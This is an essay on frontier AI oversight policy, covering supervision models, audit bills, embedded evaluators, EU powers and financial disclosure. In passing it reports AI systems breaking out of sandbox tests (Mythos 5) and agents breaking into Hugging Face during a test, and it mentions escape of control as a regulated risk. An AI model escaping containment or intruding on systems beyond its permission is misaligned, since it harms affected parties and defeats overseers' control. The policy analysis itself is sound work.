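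Banking and nuclear power show what dedicated, continuous supervision involves. "Dedicated" means a team works on one company for long enough to understand it. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned solely to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. "Continuous" means supervisors receive information all the time. Large banks send them some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors also meet managers regularly and occasionally study one subject in depth. They mostly check whether the bank has a sound process for managing risk, and examine the underlying data when they doubt what the bank has told them. An AI supervisor could similarly begin by examining how a developer reviews its models, then try to reproduce a test result that looked surprising.

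The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations resident inspectors at power plants. This makes sense where an inspector has to look at physical equipment. UK bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, and AI supervisors probably could too, except when they need to examine model weights.

Such close supervision is practical only when there are few companies to watch. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at roughly five to ten. Supervising them all with teams of the size the Federal Reserve used would take between 75 and 200 people. The comparison with banks and nuclear plants is also weaker because there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, and nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of damage to a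 reactor core. Supporters of supervision take the lack of a measure for AI as a reason to prefer officials with discretion to fixed rules. It also means that a developer ordered to delay a release would have no accepted standard for challenging the order.

### Watching the company instead of the model

A supervisor needs to know which companies to supervise. Many proposals base this on the amount of computing used to train a model, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should use characteristics of the company instead, and suggest its annual spending on AI research or computing as one possible test.

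Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem before answering, and it performed better when given more computing power while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047, which relied on the 10^26 threshold, would almost certainly have missed it.

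The threshold is also hard to calculate. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count computing spent on failed training runs, or on a model that writes training data for another model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that falls below it. A law based only on the successor's training would not cover that model, but a law based on spending would still cover the company.

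Regulators who examine the company can also learn things that no test of a model would reveal, such as how staff protect secret training methods or prevent an insider from sabotaging safety systems. But Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, so their argument is compatible with both light disclosure duties and supervision. A spending threshold would miss a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply.

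### Auditors between companies and the state

Governments can also require developers to hire outsiders to examine them, as Illinois's SB 315 does. A federal discussion draft released in June 2026 would expand the idea considerably, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details how a federal audit system might work. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, a judgement that California's law does not require.

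Verifiers could see unredacted records, speak to staff and examine systems. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifiers another seven to judge whether it was adequate. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

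If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. The bill still relies on the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise, because its duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $10 billion but kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill.

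Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for rules that went "beyond transparency", and the company published its proposals that month. In October, Politico obtained a private draft that Anthropic's representatives had shown to lawmakers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

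Both bills set the threshold for intervention at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model with an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington and would let no other agency suspend a model. Anthropic's draft also covers fewer dangers. Both bills cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, but only the FRONTIER Act covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and certain serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

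Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, public risk disclosures and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Illinois could therefore lose the audits that make its law distinctive. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which the draft is based, argued that states should keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong federal law. The public benefit of replacing state audits with federal reviews depends on whether the reviews are at least as demanding.

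### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has also started to give outsiders continuing access without waiting for a law. Amodei promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six companies, including these two, then signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent evaluation.

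In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees. The evaluators could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and notice problems its own staff had overlooked. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

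The first team began work in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it does not reveal the redacted content.

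Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The publication terms matter because Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried.

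Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Federal Reserve's teams of 15 to 20 support his point that six is too few, but the difference in power matters more. A bank examiner has a legal right to be in the bank and works for an authority that can order changes. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to grant it, and it can publish a warning but cannot delay a release.

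### Powers to compel answers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must explain the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline. It made its first information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over these developers began.

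Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can require access through the model's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Officials can therefore move from documents to black-box tests, and perhaps to deeper access, without a new law. A developer that refuses access can face the same fines as for other breaches of the Act.

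These powers do not amount to continuous supervision, because the Commission has to start each request or evaluation. They could still support regular contact if officials used them often.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can also demand documents and testimony. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can examine whether a company misled customers about a product's safety or treated them unfairly. It is less suited to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because it has no general power to approve models beforehand.

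US federal testing is mostly voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, 2026). A voluntary review can give officials good technical access, because a developer has no reason to treat the testers as opponents and may want their expertise, especially on cyberattacks. But the developer can decline the review or limit what the testers see.

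Events that month showed what can happen when a government has few options between voluntary testing and a ban. On June 12 the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. According to LawAI, this meant in practice that Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. LawAI called this a de facto licensing regime and argued for federal legislation. Anthropic's most advanced models were offline for nearly three weeks. A supervisor of the kind Wills describes could have demanded test results first, then asked for stronger filters, and restricted the model only if those steps failed. It might have reached the same decision, but Anthropic would have known earlier what officials wanted.

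### Capture, dependence and delay

Supervisors may come to favour the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. They spend their days with a company's staff, may start to share its assumptions, and may hope for a much better-paid job there. Discretion makes this worse because an official can be lenient without breaking any rule, and confidentiality makes that leniency hard for outsiders to notice.

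Banking and nuclear regulators can guard against lenient supervision in several ways. They can reassign supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before joining a company they supervised, and ask another agency to review their work. They can also examine the same question at every company at once, so that lenient treatment of one stands out. Reassignment loses some of the detailed knowledge that justified having a dedicated team, and a long wait before industry work makes it harder for an agency to recruit people whom developers also want to hire. Comparing companies seems the most promising defence because it avoids both problems.

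Private auditors face a more direct conflict of interest, since the company they examine usually pays them. A developer that dislikes a critical report could hire someone else the following year. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture may do honest work, but an evaluator involved in such a large joint project has more to lose from a dispute than an outsider would.

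Even an evaluator with no financial stake can depend on a company's goodwill. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that the four participating companies could leave the process silently at any time. It also said that it had tried not to invite prominent comparisons between them, and that future assessments needed clearer standards for disclosure.

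The FRONTIER Act would address this by making the verifier's business depend on the government as well. A verifier would need a licence, which the Commerce Department would have to revoke if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report bad news. But the bill weakens that incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Developers would also still choose which licensed verifier to hire. A stronger version would have the government assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers, much as fees on banks often fund bank supervisors.

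Developers are likely to object most strongly to delay. If a supervisor takes two months to understand a model, customers wait two months longer for a useful product. A cautious official may also keep asking for more tests, because the public will blame them for an accident but not for a late release. Wills accepts that officials could use their powers too vigorously and that flexible standards leave companies unsure how to comply. He therefore proposes that regulators start by gathering information and leave most releases alone.

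Continuous access could shorten some reviews. An official who has followed a model's training already knows which results to check and doesn't have to learn everything in the week before launch. The proposals also differ in how much they would slow a release. Hawley and Blumenthal would make developers submit models for testing before selling them. The FRONTIER Act would not require a verifier's approval before release, so a developer could launch a model between two six-monthly reports. That avoids most of the delay, but a verifier might not assess a dangerous model until customers, or the developer's own staff, had been using it for months.

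## The case for seeing money, ownership and market power

Inspectors and auditors would study a developer's models and how its staff handle them. Some critics think this would overlook commercial pressure, the usual reason a company would release a model too early. A developer that owes its computing suppliers tens of billions of dollars within a year, as Anthropic does, needs income from new products to pay them. These critics want regulators to look first at a developer's accounts, owners and contracts.

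### Profit as a source of risk

The AI Disclosures Project makes this case most directly. Technologist Tim O'Reilly and economist Ilan Strauss lead the project at the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that the risks the public needs to hear about come from competition for profit and market share rather than from runaway models. They call for a "prospectus" for AI.

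Their main example is social media, which began as a way to keep in touch with friends. The companies made more money when people kept scrolling, so they redesigned their feeds to hold attention. Strauss and O'Reilly think AI companions and endless feeds of generated video will follow the same path. A safety test at launch could miss this kind of harm, because the harm comes from changes the company makes later to raise revenue. The example applies less well to the dangers in the state laws. A developer doesn't profit when its model helps someone build a weapon, though it may profit from skipping the test that would have revealed the problem.

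Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a broader argument in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Ramzanali is a former deputy director of the White House science office, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech*. They argue that governments take on "regulatory debt" when they stretch old laws over new industries, much as programmers take on "technical debt" when they use shortcuts that make every later change harder. In 1973, for example, a federal committee proposed that nobody should keep secret databases about people. Congress applied the principle only to federal agencies, then passed narrow laws for particular kinds of company data, including one for video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

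Ramzanali and Lenhart see the new frontier AI laws as more piecemeal fixes. Developers depend on web data, cloud services, search engines and app stores, and Congress never dealt with the power of the companies that control them. They want a new expert agency to handle safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together. Such an agency could see that one company was a developer's investor, supplier and customer, when separate authorities might each see only one of those roles. But Congress could take years to create the agency, and Ramzanali and Lenhart concede that a narrower measure may be better than nothing.

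Competition authorities have their own reasons for wanting this information. In July 2024 the US, EU and UK authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI. They were concerned that a few companies could control essential inputs such as chips and data, that companies already dominant in digital markets could extend their power into AI, and that large companies could use partnerships to absorb potential challengers.

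Financial-stability authorities worry about risks that could arise even if every AI model worked perfectly, because a supplier or its lenders could still get into trouble. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned in November 2024 that banks and insurers could come to depend on the same few AI providers. In December 2025 the Bank of England pointed to the growing use of debt to build AI data centres, which could spread losses to lenders if AI valuations fell.

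### What regulators would ask for

The table lists the main information that these arguments call for, the decisions it would support, and what can make it misleading.

| Information | Decision it serves | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Audited revenue and losses | Whether a law covers the developer, and whether to prepare for its failure | A run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a year, is not audited |
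| Share terms and control rights | Whom to hold responsible for the company's choices | Votes may not match the share of the company someone owns |
| Debt, including debt in separate vehicles | Whether lenders should hold more capital against losses | The developer may depend on a loan that another company took out |
| Cloud and chip commitments | Whether a drop in sales could cause a default, and which suppliers it would hurt | The developer may be able to cancel some commitments |
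| Exclusivity clauses | Whether to investigate a supplier for shutting out rivals | A large discount for loyalty can have the same effect |
| Ownership links | Whether to review a partnership as a merger | A supplier may hold non-voting shares or invest through a fund |
| Computing capacity | Which companies to inspect for large training runs | A developer may rent capacity from several companies |
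| Safety spending | Whether to ask why safety work shrank when money was short | Companies can define safety work differently |

Officials would need the details behind headline figures for losses and shareholdings. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), but most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into the company's shares. Its operating loss was $693 million. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports, so a list of the largest shareholders would not show who controls the company.

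Regulators also need economic information to know which safety rules apply to a developer. New York's main duties cover frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. The duties therefore apply to a laboratory with little revenue if a company above the threshold controls it, but not if that company merely has influence over it. An official may have to read the shareholder agreement to tell control from influence. The top tier of the federal FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

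Safety spending is the hardest item to measure. Because some techniques improve both safety and the product, a company could count the same engineer's salary as either safety or product spending. Regulators would probably learn more by tracking one company's figure over time under a fixed definition than by comparing companies.

### How large companies avoid public reporting

Private companies are exempt from most of the reporting that US securities law requires of listed ones, although they are still barred from defrauding investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, blame the JOBS Act of 2012. Before then, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record, which pushed Google and Facebook towards the stock market. The Act raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited (wealthy or professional)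 investors. It also stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay.

Investors can reduce the count further by pooling their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one investment. The law normally counts each vehicle as one shareholder. If 40 vehicles with 100 investors each put money into the developer, the developer adds only 40 shareholders to its count rather than 4,000.

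The exemption covers fewer frontier developers than it did a year ago. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, listed in June 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and Anthropic has since followed. But both companies chose when to list, and Anthropic was five years old when its finances first became fully public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Listed companies' accounts can also leave gaps, because a large company may combine its AI business with other activities. Alphabet's US filings, for instance, do not give separate results for Google DeepMind.

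### Deals that escape merger review

Companies usually have to notify a competition authority before a large merger, and many authorities judge size by annual sales, or turnover. The EU's main test requires notification if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. A technology company with €100 billion in turnover, much of it in Europe, would therefore have to notify the European Commission before paying €150 million for a supermarket chain with €300 million in EU turnover. It would not have to notify the Commission before paying €20 billion for a young AI developer with €40 million in EU turnover, because the developer also falls below the EU's alternative test.

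The United States relies more on the value of the deal, and Germany and Austria have added their own value tests. Such a test would cover the €20 billion purchase but not every partnership, because US rules generally require no notice when a company buys non-voting shares or signs a supply contract. A cloud company can therefore invest in a developer, sell it computing power and secure early access to its models without legally acquiring it.

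Authorities have struggled to decide where influence becomes control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and took until March 2025 to conclude that it could not review the partnership as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the then £70 million threshold and the two companies did not have a large enough combined share of any UK market.

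A company can also hire a rival's staff instead of buying the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the team at Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid for a licence to its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it. The German authority also considered it a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

### Accounts and ownership

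Strauss and colleagues propose making the largest private companies report as public ones do. Regulators would count the investors behind each special purpose vehicle, so the 4,000 people in the earlier example would count as 4,000 investors. The proposal would also narrow the exclusion for employees and limit how much a company could raise privately before it had to report. Strauss and colleagues suggest a lifetime limit of $1 billion or 250 shareholders. Anthropic would probably have reached it in 2023, when its annual revenue was $41 million, so a fundraising limit can cover a young developer that a revenue test would miss. Unless Congress restricted the limit, it would also apply to companies in every other industry, including many that pose no comparable risk.

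Companies would add a section on AI to their annual reports, covering who oversees it, how they test and monitor their systems, and which outside models, data sources and cloud suppliers they depend on. They would also have four business days to announce a material AI incident, such as a failure that misprices loans or the sudden loss of a supplier's model. The same deadline already applies to material cyberattacks. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

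Securities law has the advantage of an existing enforcement system. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions in its 2024 financial year and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. By comparison, California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

New York has already added ownership to its registration system. Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other reported facts change materially.

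For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. Few listed companies have an owner with a stake that large, so Anthropic's statement may list no owners. It is also unclear whether the founders' 50.1% of votes counts as a 50% "interest". Federal law normally requires investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their holdings, which partly fills the gap. A supplier with a large non-voting stake could still avoid disclosure under both rules.

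A developer that fails to file, or to correct a false statement, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so it takes in $1,000 about every half second. A stronger sanction bars a large developer without a current statement from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against developers that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The statement leaves out debt, contracts and revenue, so a regulator could learn who owns a private developer but not who its creditors are.

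### Partnerships, computing clusters and common suppliers

A duty to notify partnerships would give competition authorities the contracts that merger rules don't cover. Existing laws already require some notifications. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission about acquisitions of digital businesses, whatever their turnover. In the UK, companies that the CMA has designated as especially powerful in a digital market must report some share purchases, starting at a 15% stake. Neither law covers a developer that promises to buy all its computing from one supplier without selling it any shares.

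A broader rule could require notice when a large supplier combines an investment in a developer with a computing contract, exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The companies would file the contracts and wait a short time while officials decided whether to investigate. Ordinary cloud customers would not have to file, because their suppliers have not invested in them. The filings would reveal circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

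President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the US Commerce Department to require companies to report on powerful models and large computing clusters, which are groups of connected chips. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would include activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the department never completed the rule.

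The proposed threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the state laws. Officials could therefore have used cluster reports to identify who was able to train a frontier model within a month, even if no training had started.

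*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments need to track clusters of AI chips to keep the option of restraining AI development. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments can track new chips more easily than those already sold. Smuggled chips and secret military sites would be much harder to count. A list of large clusters also wouldn't show who was using a finished model, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

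A fixed threshold would also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer could match an earlier model after two years with 9 to 3,600 times less computing. That range is too wide to plan around, but even at the low estimate, officials would have to revise the threshold often.

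Stability authorities need a different list, showing which services depend on the same supplier. The EU already requires banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. If 300 banks buy chatbots from five companies, the registers could show that all five chatbots use the same model in the same cloud, even though the market looks fairly diverse. Officials could then supervise the supplier more closely and ask the banks to prepare alternatives. Because the registers cover only finance, they would not show how many hospitals would lose service at the same time. The registers also show who would suffer if a developer failed, but officials need the developer's accounts and contracts to judge how likely that is.

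### Investors, rivals and safety

Regulators need to request financial information from developers themselves, even though large investors can refuse to fund a developer until it opens its books. Investors use what they learn to make their own decisions. According to Cyprus Mail, some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. But investors have no duty to pass this information to a regulator, and their interests can differ from the public's. For example, a shareholder may welcome an exclusivity clause that worries a competition authority because it keeps rivals out. An easy first step would be to require developers to send regulators the same financial material that they give large investors.

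Publishing commercial details could also help rivals collude. When a few companies can see each other's prices, each knows that the others will quickly match a price cut, so it has less reason to make one. In 1993 the Danish competition authority, hoping to increase competition, began publishing individual suppliers' prices for ready-mixed concrete. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year.

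This is a strong argument against publishing each developer's chip prices or planned capacity, but a much weaker one against naming its owners. Listed companies already publish their revenue. Regulators can also keep sensitive contracts confidential, as US authorities do with merger filings, and publish only industry totals. The risk is greater under the plan to extend securities reporting, because those reports are public.

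The most serious objection is that regulators can learn little from financial information about whether a model is safe. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 event reports mentioning AI that 1,741 public companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters, and safety rarely came up. Using a small AI model, they classified two-thirds of the reports as positive in tone. Partnership on AI's *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever* also found significant gaps when it reviewed formal reports from 50 companies. Strauss and colleagues take their results as a reason to write more specific rules.

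More specific rules might not be enough, because materiality depends on what matters to investors. Suppose an AI failure has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm to the public, and courts would make the developer pay $1 billion of it. The expected harm is $500 million, but the expected cost to the company is only $10 million. A developer with Anthropic's revenue could reasonably consider that immaterial. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

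Even so, the same document contains facts that a test of the model would not reveal. According to Mowshowitz, it says that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A regulator would know from this that Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep automating its research. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, as Mint reports. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be about $1.7–2.3 billion, which the company would risk losing if it closed those customers' accounts. A safety regulator would therefore have good reason to ask how quickly Anthropic acts against such customers, although it would need the usage logs to find out what they were doing.

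## The case for asking for less, or leaving the reading to others

Some critics think officials would do better with less information than safety reports, inspections and contract filings would give them. One group says the state can act on the harm an AI system causes without knowing how the system works. Another says the state could not make sense of the information even if officials collected it. Both arguments are reasons not to collect large amounts of detail about models, and several proposals would have private examiners review that detail instead.

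### Regulating the use

Use-based regulation governs what people and companies do with AI rather than how developers build it. A bank that refuses loans to people because of their race breaks US lending law whether a clerk, a formula or an AI model made the decision. A regulator has to show what happened to the applicants, and a court can order the bank to hand over the records the case requires. The state therefore gathers information only about systems that seem to have harmed someone.

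The Trump administration has moved towards this position. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that it has publicly resisted anything resembling "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines), though officials admit in private that they cannot stay out entirely. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson both say the government will strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct. Ferguson also warns that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

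Reporting costs weigh more on smaller developers, which supports the worry that reporting rules could become a moat for the largest ones. A reporting system that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but only 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of their requirements. But a developer that passes the threshold takes on the full cost while competing with companies many times its size.

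Officials may also mistake paperwork for knowledge. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. She counted 767 uses of "risk" in the final text of the EU AI Act and 101 in President Biden's executive order on AI. The order never mentions uncertainty, and the Act mentions only the legal kind. In her view, both rest on the assumption that companies know the dangers of their systems well enough to plan for them. An official can confirm that a plan exists and names a responsible person without learning whether it covers the danger that matters.

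Word counts are weak evidence, but the problem is real. Even a complete risk plan for Mythos 5, if written before Anthropic's sandbox tests, could not have included how often the model broke out. Howell proposes officials with different skills, who understand the industries that use AI and can make decisions without reliable probabilities. That supports shorter forms and better staff, but it does not show that the state should stop scrutinizing developers.

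Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, gives a deeper reason to doubt that model details would help. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares neural networks, the type of program behind current AI models, to markets and living species, which are orderly although nobody designed them. Nothing in a model's training requires the result to make sense to a person. The model also has to compress its concepts, because it has far more of them than separate places to store them. OpenAI once found a single "Canada" neuron in a very small language model, but in larger models one neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers have identified tens of millions of these concepts, but Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that they may never find many of the rare ones.

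Ball concludes that rules demanding perfect explanations will age badly. He still expects engineers to make models fairly, perhaps very, predictable. He also borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. If that is true of AI models, it weakens the case for collecting design documents but strengthens the case for testing.

The White House currently asks AI developers for very little. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord that six companies signed in September as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company will have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reads the audit reports and makes sure problems are fixed. None of these measures includes reporting to the government. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá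 umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that by December the companies had promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors before the end of the year, and wanted the committees to meet by January 31, 2027.

Use-based regulation works best for harms that are common, visible and small enough for a company to pay for. A court can compensate people whom a bank wrongly refused, but it cannot undo an epidemic, and no developer could compensate all the victims. Some harm occurs before anyone uses the product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests. A rule about how customers use AI would not have applied, though laws on hacking and negligence might. The administration has asked its Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies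 responsible. The use-based argument depends on the claim that they can, which the administration's own officials have therefore not yet established.

### The argument that the state cannot see enough

*Why Sovereignty No Longer Compiles* starts from the opposite premise, that governments badly need to see AI systems but cannot. The argument in its opening chapter has five steps.

1. Nobody can fully explain a large model, including the company that built it.
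2. Each government sees only part of a system that crosses borders. In the chapter's example of a credit-scoring model used in more than fifty countries, US regulators see the data flows inside the United States, Europeans read documents that privacy law requires, and Chinese officials watch servers in China.
3. Developers improve models faster than governments make rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced a revision, and the Act entered into force only in August 2024. Governments cannot simply speed this up, because consultation and debate give a law its legitimacy.
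4. The people who understand the models best work for developers, which can offer them shares, computing power and expert colleagues that a government cannot match.
5. Regulators who cannot observe a system read documents about it instead. Companies respond by perfecting the documents, which drift away from the systems they describe. Regulators then ask for more documents, and the drift gets worse.

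The chapter predicts that practical authority will pass to law firms, accounting networks and consultancies, because they work inside many companies and turn legal duties into procedures. It claims that large advisory firms had templates for complying with the AI Act within weeks of its entry into force, months before detailed official guidance, though it adds in a note that the pace varied by firm.

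Some of these steps are weaker than others. An official in Manchester can check how a lender's model treats local applicants without knowing what the same model does in Mumbai. The AI Act example shows how long it takes to write a law, but officials can act much faster once they have powers, as the Commission did with its first information requests. The shortage of expertise and the drift of compliance documents are harder to dismiss. The drift should worry anyone who relies on safety frameworks, though the chapter describes it without documenting a case.

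*Governing Hyperobjects* makes a more philosophical version of the argument. The philosopher Timothy Morton uses "hyperobject" to mean something real but so spread out in space and time that nobody can see it whole, such as global warming. The essay treats AI as a hyperobject and concludes that governments cannot regulate it from outside. It proposes building rules into the technology itself, for example with smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. But the essay also concedes that regulators can easily target and contain any particular AI model. The laws on frontier developers concern particular models and companies, so this concession greatly weakens the argument against them.

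### Testing what nobody can explain

The chapter's most important claim for policy is that more disclosure, more audits and stricter compliance cannot solve the problem of opaque models. This is true if the aim is to explain a model completely, but regulators often have a different aim.

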